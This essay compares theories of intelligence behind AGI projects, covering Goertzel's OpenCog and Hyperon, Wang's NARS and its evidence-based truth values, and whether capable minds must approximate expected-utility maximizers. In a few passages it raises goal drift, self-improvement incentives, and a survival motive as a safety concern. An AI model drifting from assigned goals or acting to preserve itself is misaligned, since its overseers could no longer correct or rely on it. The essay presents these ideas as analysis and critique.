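- Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) decide which items deserve computing time. When an item becomes important, some of its importance spreads to items linked to it.

If a small robot running the finished design is asked to fetch a ball that has rolled out of sight, the request enters the Atomspace as a goal. The ball becomes important, and importance spreads from it to the box it was rolling toward and to past episodes with rolling things. Thousands of other items, such as the colour of the ceiling, get almost none, so the other processes ignore them.

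PLN then estimates where the ball is. Suppose the probability that the ball kept rolling toward the box is 0.8. If it did, the probability that it is now behind the box is 0.9, and if it didn't, 0.1. The overall probability that it is behind the box is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Confidence in this estimate is low if the robot has watched only two balls roll and high if it has watched two hundred.

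If the robot can choose among 20 movements at each of six steps towards getting the ball, there are 20^6, or 64 million, possible sequences, and each extra step multiplies that number by 20. PLN can reduce the number by inferring, for example, that grasping is pointless until the robot is facing the ball and that reaching through the box won't work. If such inferences leave only three sensible movements at each step, 729 sequences remain. The preference for short programs favours "go round the obstacle, then grasp" over a list of exact footsteps, and the shorter program will still work when someone moves the box.

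The program learner can also help PLN. If PLN has no evidence about whether the box will slide, the program learner can try a push, and the result goes into the Atomspace as evidence for PLN.

Goertzel called this mutual help cognitive synergy. Each method has problems on which the number of possibilities explodes, and he expected the other methods to be able to help when that happened. For this to work, a process must detect that it lacks the information to continue alone and be able to use what the others have stored, so he wanted one shared store. Separate programs that exchanged only finished answers would miss most of the benefit.

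With unlimited computing power, none of this would be necessary. AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, searches all programs up to a certain length and running time at every step. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, so nobody can run such a search at a useful size. Goertzel thought a practical AGI would do something similar, but with shortcuts that work well for the goals and environments it actually meets. Muehlhauser's view was similar, since he also wanted computable approximations of Solomonoff induction. But Goertzel doubted that starting from the ideal would produce a powerful system, and he focused on the shortcuts.

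### Explicit and implicit goals

OpenCog had explicit goals. Goertzel told Dambrot that his team had programmed novelty as one of the system's top-level demands, which meant both finding new things in the world and learning new things internally. He feared that without this demand, the system would satisfy its basic needs and then have nothing to do. The team measured novelty with a mathematical formula for surprise, and the system also received some reward when its expectations came true.

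However, Goertzel doubted that explicit goals alone could drive a highly intelligent system. In March 2012 he told Muehlhauser that this would take too much computation. To choose every act according to a goal, a system has to represent the goal, predict the consequences of each option and compare them. The robot would have to do this for millions of sequences just to fetch a ball, and again for every glance and shift of attention on the way. He thought that real minds therefore run partly on implicit processes, which are not represented as goals and interact with the world in complicated ways. The spread of importance from the ball to the box is a small example, because it follows links whether or not they lead anywhere useful. He suggested that such a system may naturally drift away from certain goals and toward others.

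It's true that no real machine has enough computing power to deliberate about everything, but it doesn't follow that implicit processes pull a system away from its goals. A chess program can't search to the end of most games, so it judges positions by rules of thumb, which still serve the aim of winning because its programmers chose them for that purpose. Implicit processes could serve a bad goal just as well if the system's makers, or the system itself, had tuned them to it. Drift is likely only if the processes have tendencies that tuning does not remove. Goertzel said he had a strong intuition about this but no rigorous argument, and he complained that the Institute had none for the opposite view either.

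Goertzel had a separate doubt about the goal-based definition, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. He wrote to Muehlhauser that both goal achievement and cross-domain optimization miss something that a future understanding of intelligence will include. He wanted an account in which some goals are less intelligent than others, and he saw that this would make intelligence depend partly on a system's relationship to the universe. He admitted that he had no "really crisply-formulated alternative yet". His doubt was consistent with using the goal-based definition in his work. He said that, as a mathematician, he didn't believe in right definitions, only in stating one and finding out what follows.

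### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel found the beginnings of an alternative in Weinbaum and Veitas's work on open-ended intelligence, which Goertzel and Monroe summarised as a capacity for self-transcendence through interaction with the wider world. On this account, an intelligent system mainly changes itself so that it understands the world in new ways and acquires new goals, and achieving its existing goals is secondary. A robot that fetches balls ever faster would show little open-ended intelligence, but it would show more if it became curious about why balls roll and began to build ramps.

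By 2021 he held that no single number, or list of numbers, could measure intelligence in general. He still thought people could measure aspects of it, and alongside skill at achieving goals he proposed three more, called joy, growth and choice. They depend on the idea of a pattern, which in his theory is a way of producing something that is simpler than the thing itself. The intensity of a pattern is the fraction of complexity it saves:

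intensity = (complexity of the thing − total cost of the simpler description) / complexity of the thing

Suppose a string of 1,000 digits just repeats 01. If the string has a complexity of 1,000 units and the rule for producing it has a total complexity of 20, the intensity is 980/1,000, or 0.98. He then defined joy as patterns persisting over time, and growth as new patterns appearing. His definition of choice, which is harder to follow, involves a pattern that refers to itself and a fall in "graphtropy", roughly the share of possible distinctions between things that an observer can draw.

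This is much more definite than the remarks of 2012, but three difficulties remain. How simple a description is depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of reference machine is again a problem. Goertzel also gave no rule for trading joy against growth or choice, and wrote that the relationships among these quantities were "currently not very well understood". More seriously for an argument about safety, joy and growth as he defined them have no special connection to people. A machine that covered the planet in a lasting and ever more intricate crystal would produce plenty of both. Goertzel recommended that early AGI systems also pursue concrete goals such as survival and the safety of humans, and the protection has to come from those goals because his theory of intelligence doesn't provide it.

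Goertzel made the idea central to his case in a 2025 essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He wrote that the core flaw in Yudkowsky's reasoning was to treat intelligence as pure mathematical optimization, separate from the experience, bodies and social life that shape actual minds. In his view, AGI systems are open-ended intelligences that seek both survival and self-transcendence and evolve in close connection with their surroundings. He claimed that a system able to improve itself into superintelligence would naturally tend toward nuance and adaptable relationships rather than obsession with one goal. He conceded that an obsessive superintelligence was possible in theory but saw no reason to think it likely.

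"Pure optimization" isn't quite fair to the Institute's definition, since a machine with a body and social relationships could also satisfy it. The criticism is fairer as a claim about which machines people will build, but there the essay goes beyond the theory. Defining open-ended intelligence as the ability to outgrow one's goals lets one say that such minds won't be obsessive, but it doesn't show that the most capable machines will be open-ended. Outgrowing goals isn't obviously safe either. A system that acquires new goals can lose good ones, and the wish to survive, which Goertzel included in his description, is among the motives that worried the Institute.

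### What OpenCog and Hyperon have shown

If Goertzel's theory of design were well supported, it would give his predictions about AGI some weight even without a finished definition. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) presented synergy as a hypothesis and described how the design, then named OpenCogPrime, controlled virtual agents and robots. Early in 2012, Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented perhaps half of the design.

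In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014) directly tested PLN together with ECAN on two standard problems in probabilistic reasoning. PLN coped adequately, but their preliminary finding was discouraging, because ECAN added little. Two textbook problems may have been a poor place to look for the benefit, since deciding what to ignore should matter most when there is a great deal to ignore. Still, such problems let a researcher measure whether one part of a system helps another.

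Goertzel had a further reason not to be discouraged by results from partial systems. He and a colleague had argued that a set of ten processes might be highly synergetic even if no five of them were. This could well be true, since a car with half its parts usually won't run. But it also means that disappointing results from an incomplete OpenCog are only weak evidence against the theory, and that nobody can seriously test it until the whole system is complete.

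Goertzel told Dambrot that his laboratory in China kept its robots, which cost $15,000 each and tended to fall over, in a small fenced-off area with toys they could pick up. He acknowledged that this removed much of the richness that a small child encounters. This limitation matters under his own theory, because if minds must fit their worlds, a robot's success in the pen is weak evidence about a mind for the world outside it.

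In the same interview he said he had a detailed plan that would produce a human-level thinking machine if followed for about a decade, though he admitted he could be wrong. Ten years later he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had built one. He said OpenCog and its predecessors had been used in some practical applications, and that his AGI experiments had aimed more at understanding than at impressive results. The decade did not confirm his plan, but it was not a clean test either, because he never had the money he had asked for.

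By then he was replacing OpenCog with a new version, Hyperon. It stores information in a metagraph, a network whose links can connect to other links and to whole sections of the network. He intended the metagraph to represent neural networks, logical statements and programs in the same way. The aim is still synergy, which Hyperon is meant to support better. In the 2025 essay, Goertzel wrote that his teams at SingularityNET and TrueAGI were designing Hyperon for self-understanding, deep reflection and moral agency. He thought these would make good outcomes more likely but not guarantee them. He described them as aims and reported no tests of them.

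The essay contrasts Hyperon with large language models, which Goertzel believed lack the cognitive architecture that human-level AGI needs. Their success still poses a problem for his view. A language model has no separate engines for logic, program learning and attention like OpenCog's, yet it can write programs, reason in words and answer questions on most subjects. He could reply that similar divisions of labour form inside the network during training, as he and Monroe would have expected of any workable design. That reply would preserve the theory of synergy, but he would have to give up the claim that engineers must build the parts in by hand.

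## Wang and NARS: intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and time

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Wang was director of research at Goertzel's company Webmind from January 2000 to April 2001, so he was there in the year Yudkowsky came to argue for caution. Wang and Goertzel both started from the fact that a real mind has limited resources. Goertzel kept a definition of intelligence based on goals and concluded that a limited mind needs a suitable architecture, while Wang made the limits part of the definition.

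Wang had defined intelligence this way since 1995. The short form of his definition is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019), he explained his reasons at length and compared the definition with its rivals.

### Insufficient knowledge and resources

A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem, in Wang's sense, if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it can afford to carry the procedure out. A pocket calculator has both when it multiplies two numbers, but a person choosing a career has neither. Wang's Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR) is that an intelligent system is normally in the second situation. Wang broke the assumption into three requirements:

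- The system is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to manage them.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, including when it is busy, and an answer loses value the longer it takes.
- It is open. People may tell it or ask it anything, provided they use a form it can read, even if the new information contradicts its beliefs or the new task is beyond its skills.

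A household robot with one small processor meets all three if the smoke alarm goes off while it is planning dinner and a guest then asks it to mend a violin.

Wang included the first requirement, which seems trivial because every physical machine is finite, because theoretical models of intelligence usually ignore it. The third distinguishes AIKR from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's account of how people decide with limited time and information. A system with limited resources can cope by accepting only the tasks it knows it can handle, as a chess program does, but an open system can't restrict its tasks in this way.

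Wang said that a system is short of knowledge and time when it starts on a problem. It doesn't know then whether it will succeed, and it has no ready-made procedure to rely on. This was his answer to the possible objection that a system that solves a problem must have had enough of both.

Under AIKR no answer is guaranteed to be right, because the future may differ from the past and the system has to skip some possibilities it knows are relevant. Some answers are still better than others, and Wang used the term relative rationality for doing as well as one's knowledge and resources allow. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), he argued that small repairs to the traditional models would not produce a theory of relative rationality, so researchers had to build one from scratch.

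Wang used "adaptation" to mean changes that a single system makes during its lifetime because of what it has experienced. This excludes natural selection, since mutations occur regardless of experience and the environment selects among them afterwards. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had to divide by resources to avoid calling natural selection more intelligent than an engineer.

### Why Wang chose a principle

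When Muehlhauser asked him in 2012 what he meant by AGI, Wang referred him to a 2008 paper, "What Do You Mean by 'AI'?", for comparisons with other definitions. In it, Wang sorted definitions of AI into five kinds according to how a computer has to resemble a person. To make the comparison exact, he described the person and the computer each as three sequences, one of perceptions, one of internal states and one of actions.

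| Kind of definition | What the computer must share with a person | Wang's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | All three sequences, including brain-like internal states | It ties intelligence to the human brain |
| Behaviour | Perceptions and actions, as in the Turing test | Human behaviour also depends on human bodies and culture |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | It is unclear which problems require intelligence |
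| Function | Abilities such as learning and planning, each studied separately | The separate parts are hard to put back together |
| Principle | The general way in which a whole history of experience leads to behaviour | Many researchers doubt that a neat principle exists |

He judged them by four standards he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should be close to the word's ordinary use, exact, fruitful for research, and simple.

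Wang thought that defining intelligence by capability met these standards poorly. If every problem requires some intelligence, AI is just another name for computing. But if intelligence is needed just for problems that only a human mind can solve, each problem stops counting as soon as somebody writes a program that solves it. Wang also thought that people don't regard trying every possibility as an intelligent method, even when it works perfectly. He wanted a definition that would count an ordinary person as intelligent and a sorting program as not intelligent at all.

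These are good reasons for an engineer not to aim at a list of solved problems, but weaker reasons for anyone else to stop caring which problems a machine can solve. Wang said that no working definition is simply wrong, because each sets a different goal for research. A preference for principles also doesn't rule out the kind of agent that interested the Institute. Wang put Hutter's work on AIXI in the same group as his own, though the two men disagree about what the principle should assume.

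### How NARS forms a belief

NARS is Wang's attempt to build a system that works under AIKR. Wang, Li and Hammer explain in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (2018) that its simplest beliefs link two terms, as in "robins are a type of bird". Things that are both robins and birds, and properties that robins share with birds, are positive evidence for this belief. A robin that wasn't a bird, or a property of birds that robins lacked, would be negative evidence.

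NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the total, then

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence grows with the amount of evidence, at a rate controlled by k, which is 1 by default. Wang and his co-authors called k a "personality parameter", since a system with a larger k needs more evidence to reach the same confidence.

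Suppose NARS contains the statement that birds fly and then receives the statement that bats fly. One of its rules produces the tentative conclusion that bats are birds, a kind of guess logicians call abduction. The evidence is a single shared property, so the frequency is 1 and the confidence is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. NARS then receives the information that bats, like birds, have wings and warm blood, but that they lack feathers. Three of the four pieces of evidence are now positive, so the frequency is 3/4 = 0.75 and the confidence is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

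The confidence of 0.8 indicates how much one more piece of evidence could change the frequency, which will be 4/5 if that evidence is positive and 3/5 if it is negative. These two values are 0.2 apart, which is 1 minus the confidence. The next piece of evidence can therefore move the frequency less when the confidence is higher.

NARS then receives a second judgment, based on four other properties. Bats have a backbone, as birds do, but no beak or gizzard, and they don't lay eggs. This evidence alone gives a frequency of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.8. The revision rule pools the two bodies of evidence, so 4 pieces out of 8 are positive, giving a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 8/9, or about 0.89. Confidence rises even though the two judgments conflict, because it measures the amount of evidence, not how well the evidence agrees.

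If a teacher then tells NARS that bats are not birds, by giving "bats are birds" a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.99, that counts as 99 pieces of negative evidence, because 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99.

| What NARS has to go on | Positive / total | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Flight, wings, warm blood, feathers | 3 / 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| The same, pooled with backbone, beak, gizzard, eggs | 4 / 8 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
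| The same, pooled with the teacher's statement | 4 / 107 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

This example is simplified because it counts each property as one full piece of evidence. A zoologist would say that the missing feathers nearly settle the question, but the count gives them no more weight than any other property.

Pooling is legitimate only if the two bodies of evidence don't overlap. If the second judgment had also relied on the lack of feathers, merging the two with the revision rule would have counted that fact twice. In such cases NARS keeps one of the two judgments instead of merging them.

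Confidence never reaches 1, however much evidence there is, so NARS can revise any belief it has acquired. Wang called its logic non-axiomatic for this reason, since an axiom is a statement that one reasons from without questioning it. The logic's other rules of inference include deduction, which takes NARS from "birds have feathers" and "robins are birds" to "robins have feathers". Induction takes it from "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" to the much less certain "birds are black", which it will revise when it learns of white swans.

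Wang distinguished these truth values from probabilities. A single probability of 0.5 might come from a thousand tosses of a fair coin or from complete ignorance, and NARS can tell the two apart by their confidence. This doesn't decisively separate NARS from probability theory, since a statistician can also track how many observations an estimate rests on. The greater difference is that NARS doesn't assume its beliefs are consistent. It may hold two contradictory beliefs for a long time and revise them only when it happens to process them together, because checking every belief against every other would take more time than it has.

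### How tasks compete for time

A task in NARS is a piece of information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. New tasks come from outside, and the system's reasoning produces more, including goals derived from old ones. NARS can't finish them all, so it gives each a priority based on experience and spends more time on tasks with higher priority.

Suppose NARS can make 150 inference steps in the next second and divides them exactly in proportion to priority. A visitor's question has priority 0.8, a route to plan has 0.5, and an old puzzle about bats has 0.2. The tasks get 80, 50 and 20 steps. If a smoke alarm then adds a task with priority 1.0, that task gets 60 steps and the others drop to 48, 30 and 12. The visitor gets the best answer NARS has found by the time it has to reply, which may be worse than the answer 80 steps would have produced.

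Memory is also limited, so NARS deletes tasks and beliefs whose priority falls too low. In *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his online book, Wang described the same competition among goals, where time and space spent on one leave less for the rest. The system may derive a deleted goal again later if it has reason to. NARS may also turn out to need a belief it has deleted, a risk it can't avoid when its memory is full.

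The beliefs NARS uses for a task depend on what has priority at that moment, so it may reason differently and reach a different answer if someone asks the same question the next day. Each step still follows an algorithm, since NARS is a computer program, but no algorithm written in advance determines how it will solve a whole type of problem. Its rules of inference and its routines for managing time are mostly built in, while its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience.

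NARS will be useless if it regularly prioritizes the wrong things, however carefully it weighs evidence. AIKR explains why such a system needs priorities but doesn't specify how good they have to be.

In 2018 Wang and his colleagues wrote that they had mostly implemented the design and were testing and tuning it. *Scope and Boundary*, an undated outline of Wang's approach, lists language, mathematics, perception and movement, and self-control as remaining work, along with testing and educating the system. The small examples therefore show how NARS is supposed to reason, but they are weak evidence of how capable a complete and well-educated system would be.

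### Why AIXI does not count as intelligent

Wang told Muehlhauser that AIXI is not intelligent by his definition, because it doesn't obey the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). For Wang, intelligence is the ability to cope when one can't consider everything. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide what to ignore, what to forget or when to stop thinking.

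He also appealed to how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". As far as he knew, every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or not, and AIXI relies on the kind of exhaustive search that he thought people don't call intelligent.

AIXI also fails the real-time requirement. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and its environment take turns, so the environment stays the same however long the agent takes to calculate its next action.

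It is less clear that AIXI fails to be open. It can receive any sequence of observations, and a new environment can reward it for something unfamiliar. But if its world is computable, AIXI's hypotheses include the correct description of it from the start. NARS has to construct its ideas as it goes, and may never construct the right one.

Wang also wrote that in Hutter's model an agent's actions can change only its rewards and not the environment, which doesn't seem right as he put it. The agent's later observations can depend on everything it has done, so a cup that it breaks can stay broken. Only the rule that governs the environment stays the same. Wang had a stronger objection to the assumption that some computable rule describes the agent's world exactly. Legg and Hutter defended the assumption by pointing out that the laws of standard physics are computable, and Wang replied that we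 should not confuse a description of the world with the world.

Wang's main argument, about unlimited resources, succeeds if one accepts AIKR as part of the definition of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter had refused to build resource limits into theirs. If a real AIXI found a cure for every disease by exhaustive search, Wang would have to say that it had done so without intelligence. He could accept this, because he considered Legg and Hutter's definition different from his own, not wrong. But if the definitions merely differ, the argument gives no reason to think that AIXI would be weak or harmless. It also doesn't automatically apply to an approximation of AIXI that someone might build, since such a machine would be finite and would have to ration its computing. Wang's separate claim that NARS is not an approximation of AIXI matters more for predicting what people will build.

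### Intelligent systems that fail and programs that succeed

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to adjust to experience, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a delivery robot has found on each of 200 mornings that the lift gets it upstairs faster than the ramp. The next morning it takes the lift, which breaks down and traps it for six hours. Wang would still call the robot's behaviour adaptive, because it made sensible use of its experience. He accepted that adjusting to past experience can even make things worse if the future is different enough.

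The robot may also be slow to learn from the accident. Its belief that the lift is faster has 200 pieces of positive evidence, and one failure lowers the frequency only from 1 to 200/201. Going by this count alone, it would still choose the lift after somebody let it out.

A simpler robot that always takes the ramp would have arrived on time. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, which he called instinct in animals and computation in machines. A sorting program can sort any list faster and more reliably than a person, but on this view it isn't intelligent at all, because nothing that happens to it changes how it works.

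Wang thought intelligence helps when the world changes, but slowly enough for past experience to remain a useful guide. A fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient when conditions hardly change, and nothing works when they change chaotically. He recommended against using NARS for a job if the designer already has an efficient program for it.

This also explains why he distrusted IQ tests for machines. People are born with fairly similar problem-solving abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better. But a programmer can build a machine to do well on the test, and that machine may be unable to learn anything else.

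It is reasonable not to blame a system for bad luck. We don't call a doctor stupid when a patient dies of something nobody could have detected. But if a doctor's patients kept dying year after year while other doctors' patients recovered, we would doubt the doctor's intelligence, however hard the doctor tried to learn. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, made a mild version of this criticism. They thought Wang had captured many key components of intelligence but suggested that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when we call animals or human experts intelligent.

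Wang's account partly allows for this. He held that intelligence comes in degrees, and that one system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire more forms of knowledge, reorganise its knowledge in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently. Efficiency seems hard to judge without looking at results. He gave no scale for combining these three criteria, although he had said that an exact definition should help people determine how intelligent something is.

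### How much such a system could do

People who worry about AGI want to know what it could bring about, and Wang's definition doesn't tell them. A toy version of NARS with a dozen beliefs satisfies AIKR. So would a future version with the contents of every library and a million times the computing power, but only the second might be dangerous. Muehlhauser raised this issue in 2012 when he asked whether Wang thought humans were close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals. In his next message, Wang wrote about goals and education but didn't answer the question.

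In 2019 Wang addressed superintelligence. He agreed that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines may well, perhaps inevitably, become more intelligent than people, since their set keeps growing while ours stays about the same. But if intelligence means following certain principles, people who understand those principles well enough to build a machine have no higher intelligence to fear. The machine might solve some problems better than we can, but we could still comprehend it because we would know its principles. Wang thought that beings who worked by entirely different and incomprehensible principles would be better called "artificial gods", and that discussing them was useless. He also dismissed talk of an AI improving its own intelligence unless somebody explained what the improvement would consist of.

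This answer is a reason to avoid the word "superintelligence", but it concedes what the Institute's argument needed, because a finite system has a fixed capacity that can still be enormous. Wang and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that NARS could always do better with more resources and knowledge. Knowing a system's principles also gives less protection than Wang suggested. Many people understand how a chess program searches for moves but can't predict its next move or beat it. NARS would be harder to predict, because what it does depends on everything it has experienced and on which beliefs happen to have priority.

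Wang's better reply concerns where abilities come from. He designed NARS to start with few skills and acquire the rest, so its design alone doesn't determine what it can do. If one copy spends ten years studying chemistry and an identical copy spends them studying folk songs, they will have very different abilities despite starting with the same capacity to learn. Anyone assessing such a system would have to examine its experience as well as its code. For the same reason, Wang wanted discussions of AI safety to separate machines whose designers have completely determined their behaviour from those that acquire most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, after they start running. This is sensible advice, but following it still requires measuring a system's abilities, and doing so repeatedly as it learns.

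AIKR also highlights a danger that has little to do with great ability. Wang told Muehlhauser that a system with agreed and properly enforced goals could still cause damage in a new situation out of ignorance. Defining intelligence as success makes this danger easy to overlook, because people then imagine a machine that achieves its goals.

Wang has kept the same approach since. He published a second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic* in 2025 and, in 2026, a book in Chinese whose title means "Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation". In the abstract of a recent talk, he presented NARS as a fundamentally different vision of AGI from the one implied by today's large language models. He had already argued in 2019 that deep learning, the technique behind those models, has trouble learning in real time from information that arrives piece by piece.

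Language models are an awkward case for Wang's definition. A model whose internal settings stay fixed after training resembles what he called computation, although it can use new information within a conversation. It can also write software and answer questions on most subjects, which existing versions of NARS were not built to do. Someone using Wang's definition to decide which of the two to watch more closely would probably choose NARS.

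## Whether a capable mind must approximate an expected-utility maximizer

Real reasoners contradict themselves, run out of time and overlook options, and Wang built NARS on the assumption that no mind can avoid this. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody will have infinite computing power, but thought finite minds still have an ideal to aim at. If he was right, expected utility theory is some guide to how a very capable OpenCog or NARS would behave, even though neither Goertzel nor Wang designed his system as a maximizer.

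### Probability theory as an ideal

When Muehlhauser and Goertzel began their exchange in January 2012, Muehlhauser called his way of reasoning "Technical Rationality". It combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with the psychology of how people fall short of them. On the Bayesian view of probability, which he favoured, a reasoner gives each claim a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have an infection, and a test is positive for 90 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. After a positive result, a doctor should raise the patient's probability of infection from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, because 90 of the 180 positive results come from infected people.

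Muehlhauser argued that science succeeded because it came closer to the ideal of Technical Rationality than faith and tradition did, and that it could succeed further by coming closer still. To build an AI with the most accurate possible model of reality, he would use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory. Goertzel found this account of science naive. He agreed that ordinary scientific reasoning had a superb track record but said Technical Rationality had no track record at all.

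The comparison with faith does not settle the matter, because almost any method that lets evidence change beliefs will do better than one that doesn't. This includes the revision rule in NARS, whose truth values are not probabilities. Muehlhauser needed to show that, among methods that all respond to evidence and have the same computing time, the more Bayesian ones do better.

Goertzel also distinguished the belief that probability theory is the right standard in principle from the belief that people or machines will usually do well by applying it explicitly, although the two tend to go together. Muehlhauser held firmly to the standard but did not insist on applying it explicitly. If teaching analysts about their biases would lower the expected value of a project, he wrote, then Technical Rationality recommends not teaching them. This protects the ideal from an obvious counterexample but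 makes it less informative. If relying on intuition or habit counts as rational wherever it works best, the ideal no longer implies much about what goes on inside a successful mind.

### Omohundro's argument from waste

In his last message to Goertzel, in May 2012, recorded in the second part of their dialogue, Muehlhauser offered another reason to expect advanced systems to become optimizers by referring readers to Steve Omohundro, whose company was developing self-improving software. Omohundro (2007) had argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, that neural networks, theorem-provers and evolved programs would all come to behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks if they could improve themselves.

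John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived expected-utility maximization from a list of axioms about rational choice. Omohundro recognised that a machine with a complicated history might not obey any such axioms. He therefore tried to show that a system that violates them has a "vulnerability", his term for anything that uses up a system's resources without any benefit from the system's own point of view.

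His simplest example is what philosophers call a money pump. A driver prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each trip costs $10, and the driver always thinks that reaching the preferred place is worth the money. Starting in Palo Alto with $300, the driver goes to San Francisco, then Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, and has $270 left. After ten rounds, the driver is back in Palo Alto with no money.

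No utility function can represent the driver's preferences. It would have to assign San Francisco a higher number than Palo Alto, Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco, and Palo Alto a higher number than Berkeley, so Palo Alto's number would have to be higher than itself. Omohundro described similar losses in bets and said it was a theorem that a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

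Omohundro thought animals keep many of their vulnerabilities because evolution doesn't look ahead. A male bird once mistook its reflection in the bumper of Omohundro's family car for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this habit only if shiny bumpers were common enough to affect how many offspring such birds had. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would look for its vulnerabilities before anything exposed them and would have an incentive to remove every one it found.

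A machine needs a motive to start improving itself. Omohundro said that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, but he was also trying to explain how systems that don't yet act rationally become rational. A system with muddled preferences might not want to fix them. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) questions whether AIs would want to improve themselves. One reason they might not is that a machine that can't predict how a rewrite will change its goals may risk losing more than it would gain.

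Even if the machine does repair itself, the need to avoid waste doesn't determine what it will end up wanting. The driver can break the loop by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal stops the loss equally well. The favourite town becomes Berkeley, San Francisco or Palo Alto, depending on which preference the driver reverses.

It's also possible to avoid the loss without ranking everything. Suppose a different driver owns a house with a garage in San Francisco and prefers it to an otherwise identical house without one, but can't say whether a certain house in Berkeley is better or worse than either. If the driver accepts any exchange that isn't clearly for the worse, someone could trade them the Berkeley house for the first house, then the house without a garage for the Berkeley house, and the driver would have lost a garage for nothing. The driver can prevent this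 by never accepting a house worse than one already given up. This requires remembering past trades, but not deciding how Berkeley compares with San Francisco. So a system can avoid this pump without having a single utility function over houses.

A defender of Omohundro could reply that the second driver acts as if Berkeley had some definite value. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* draws from Omohundro and Yudkowsky the prediction that AGIs will behave *as if* they maximize expected utility. This is easier to defend, because a machine could behave that way without storing a utility function. But if we may choose the utility function afterwards, even the driver who circles the bay is maximizing utility, since we can say that the driver values long journeys. The prediction has content only if we first limit what the utilities can be about, for example to where the driver ends up and how much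 money is left.

Looking for vulnerabilities also takes time. A system that compares 1,000 options in pairs has about 166 million groups of three in which a loop could occur. Checking them all at a thousandth of a second each would take about 46 hours and would not cover longer loops. A system that uses its time well will leave many possible loops unchecked, particularly those that would do little harm or rarely come up. Omohundro's theorem describes a system with no vulnerabilities, and no limited system that faces many choices can count on having none.

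His argument is strongest for mistakes that happen often and cause large losses. A driver who keeps arriving in Palo Alto with less money has both evidence of the mistake and a reason to stop making it. We should therefore expect capable systems to become more consistent in choices that matter to them and that they face repeatedly, and expect less consistency elsewhere.

### Cox, de Finetti and minds that run out of time

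Goertzel's main objection concerned the mathematics that is supposed to show that probability theory is the correct way to reason under uncertainty. Part of this mathematics comes from Richard Cox, who in 1946 proposed a few appealing requirements for any system of plausible reasoning. According to Van Horn (2003), only systems with the same structure as probability theory satisfy them.

Goertzel focused on Cox's requirement that different ways of reaching a conclusion give the same answer. Suppose a robot has to estimate the probability that Ann is at home, but must answer before it can consider everything it knows. It might reach 0.8 if it starts with her car, which is outside, but 0.3 if it starts with her diary. To guarantee a single answer, it would have to combine all its information. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in over a billion ways, and three hundred in more ways than there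 are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods greatly reduce the work when most of the facts are unrelated, but they don't always help. Goertzel concluded that only a mind with arbitrarily much computing power could meet Cox's requirement.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern had doubts about Cox's theorem that don't depend on computing power. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), he set out several groups of assumptions that would each prove a theorem like Cox's, and judged all of them "rather strong and, arguably, not natural".

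The other argument Goertzel mentioned, from Bruno de Finetti, concerns bets. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti showed that people can avoid such sets only if their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

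The laws of probability require a person to notice that 0.6 and 0.6 add up to more than 1, which seems reasonable. They also require certainty about everything that follows logically from what one knows, a condition called logical omniscience. For example, somebody who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi should presumably give a probability of about 0.5 to the claim that it is even. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so an ideal reasoner gives the claim a probability of 1 or 0. Anyone who has looked up the digit can offer the first person a bet that is certain to lose. By de Finetti's standard the belief is therefore defective, although it was the best available without a long calculation.

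Probabilities that obey all the laws describe what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever, and no program can compute them for every mathematical statement. This is a serious gap in the ideal, because a finite mind can only ever have done a limited amount of thinking, and these probabilities don't describe what it would be sensible to believe at that stage.

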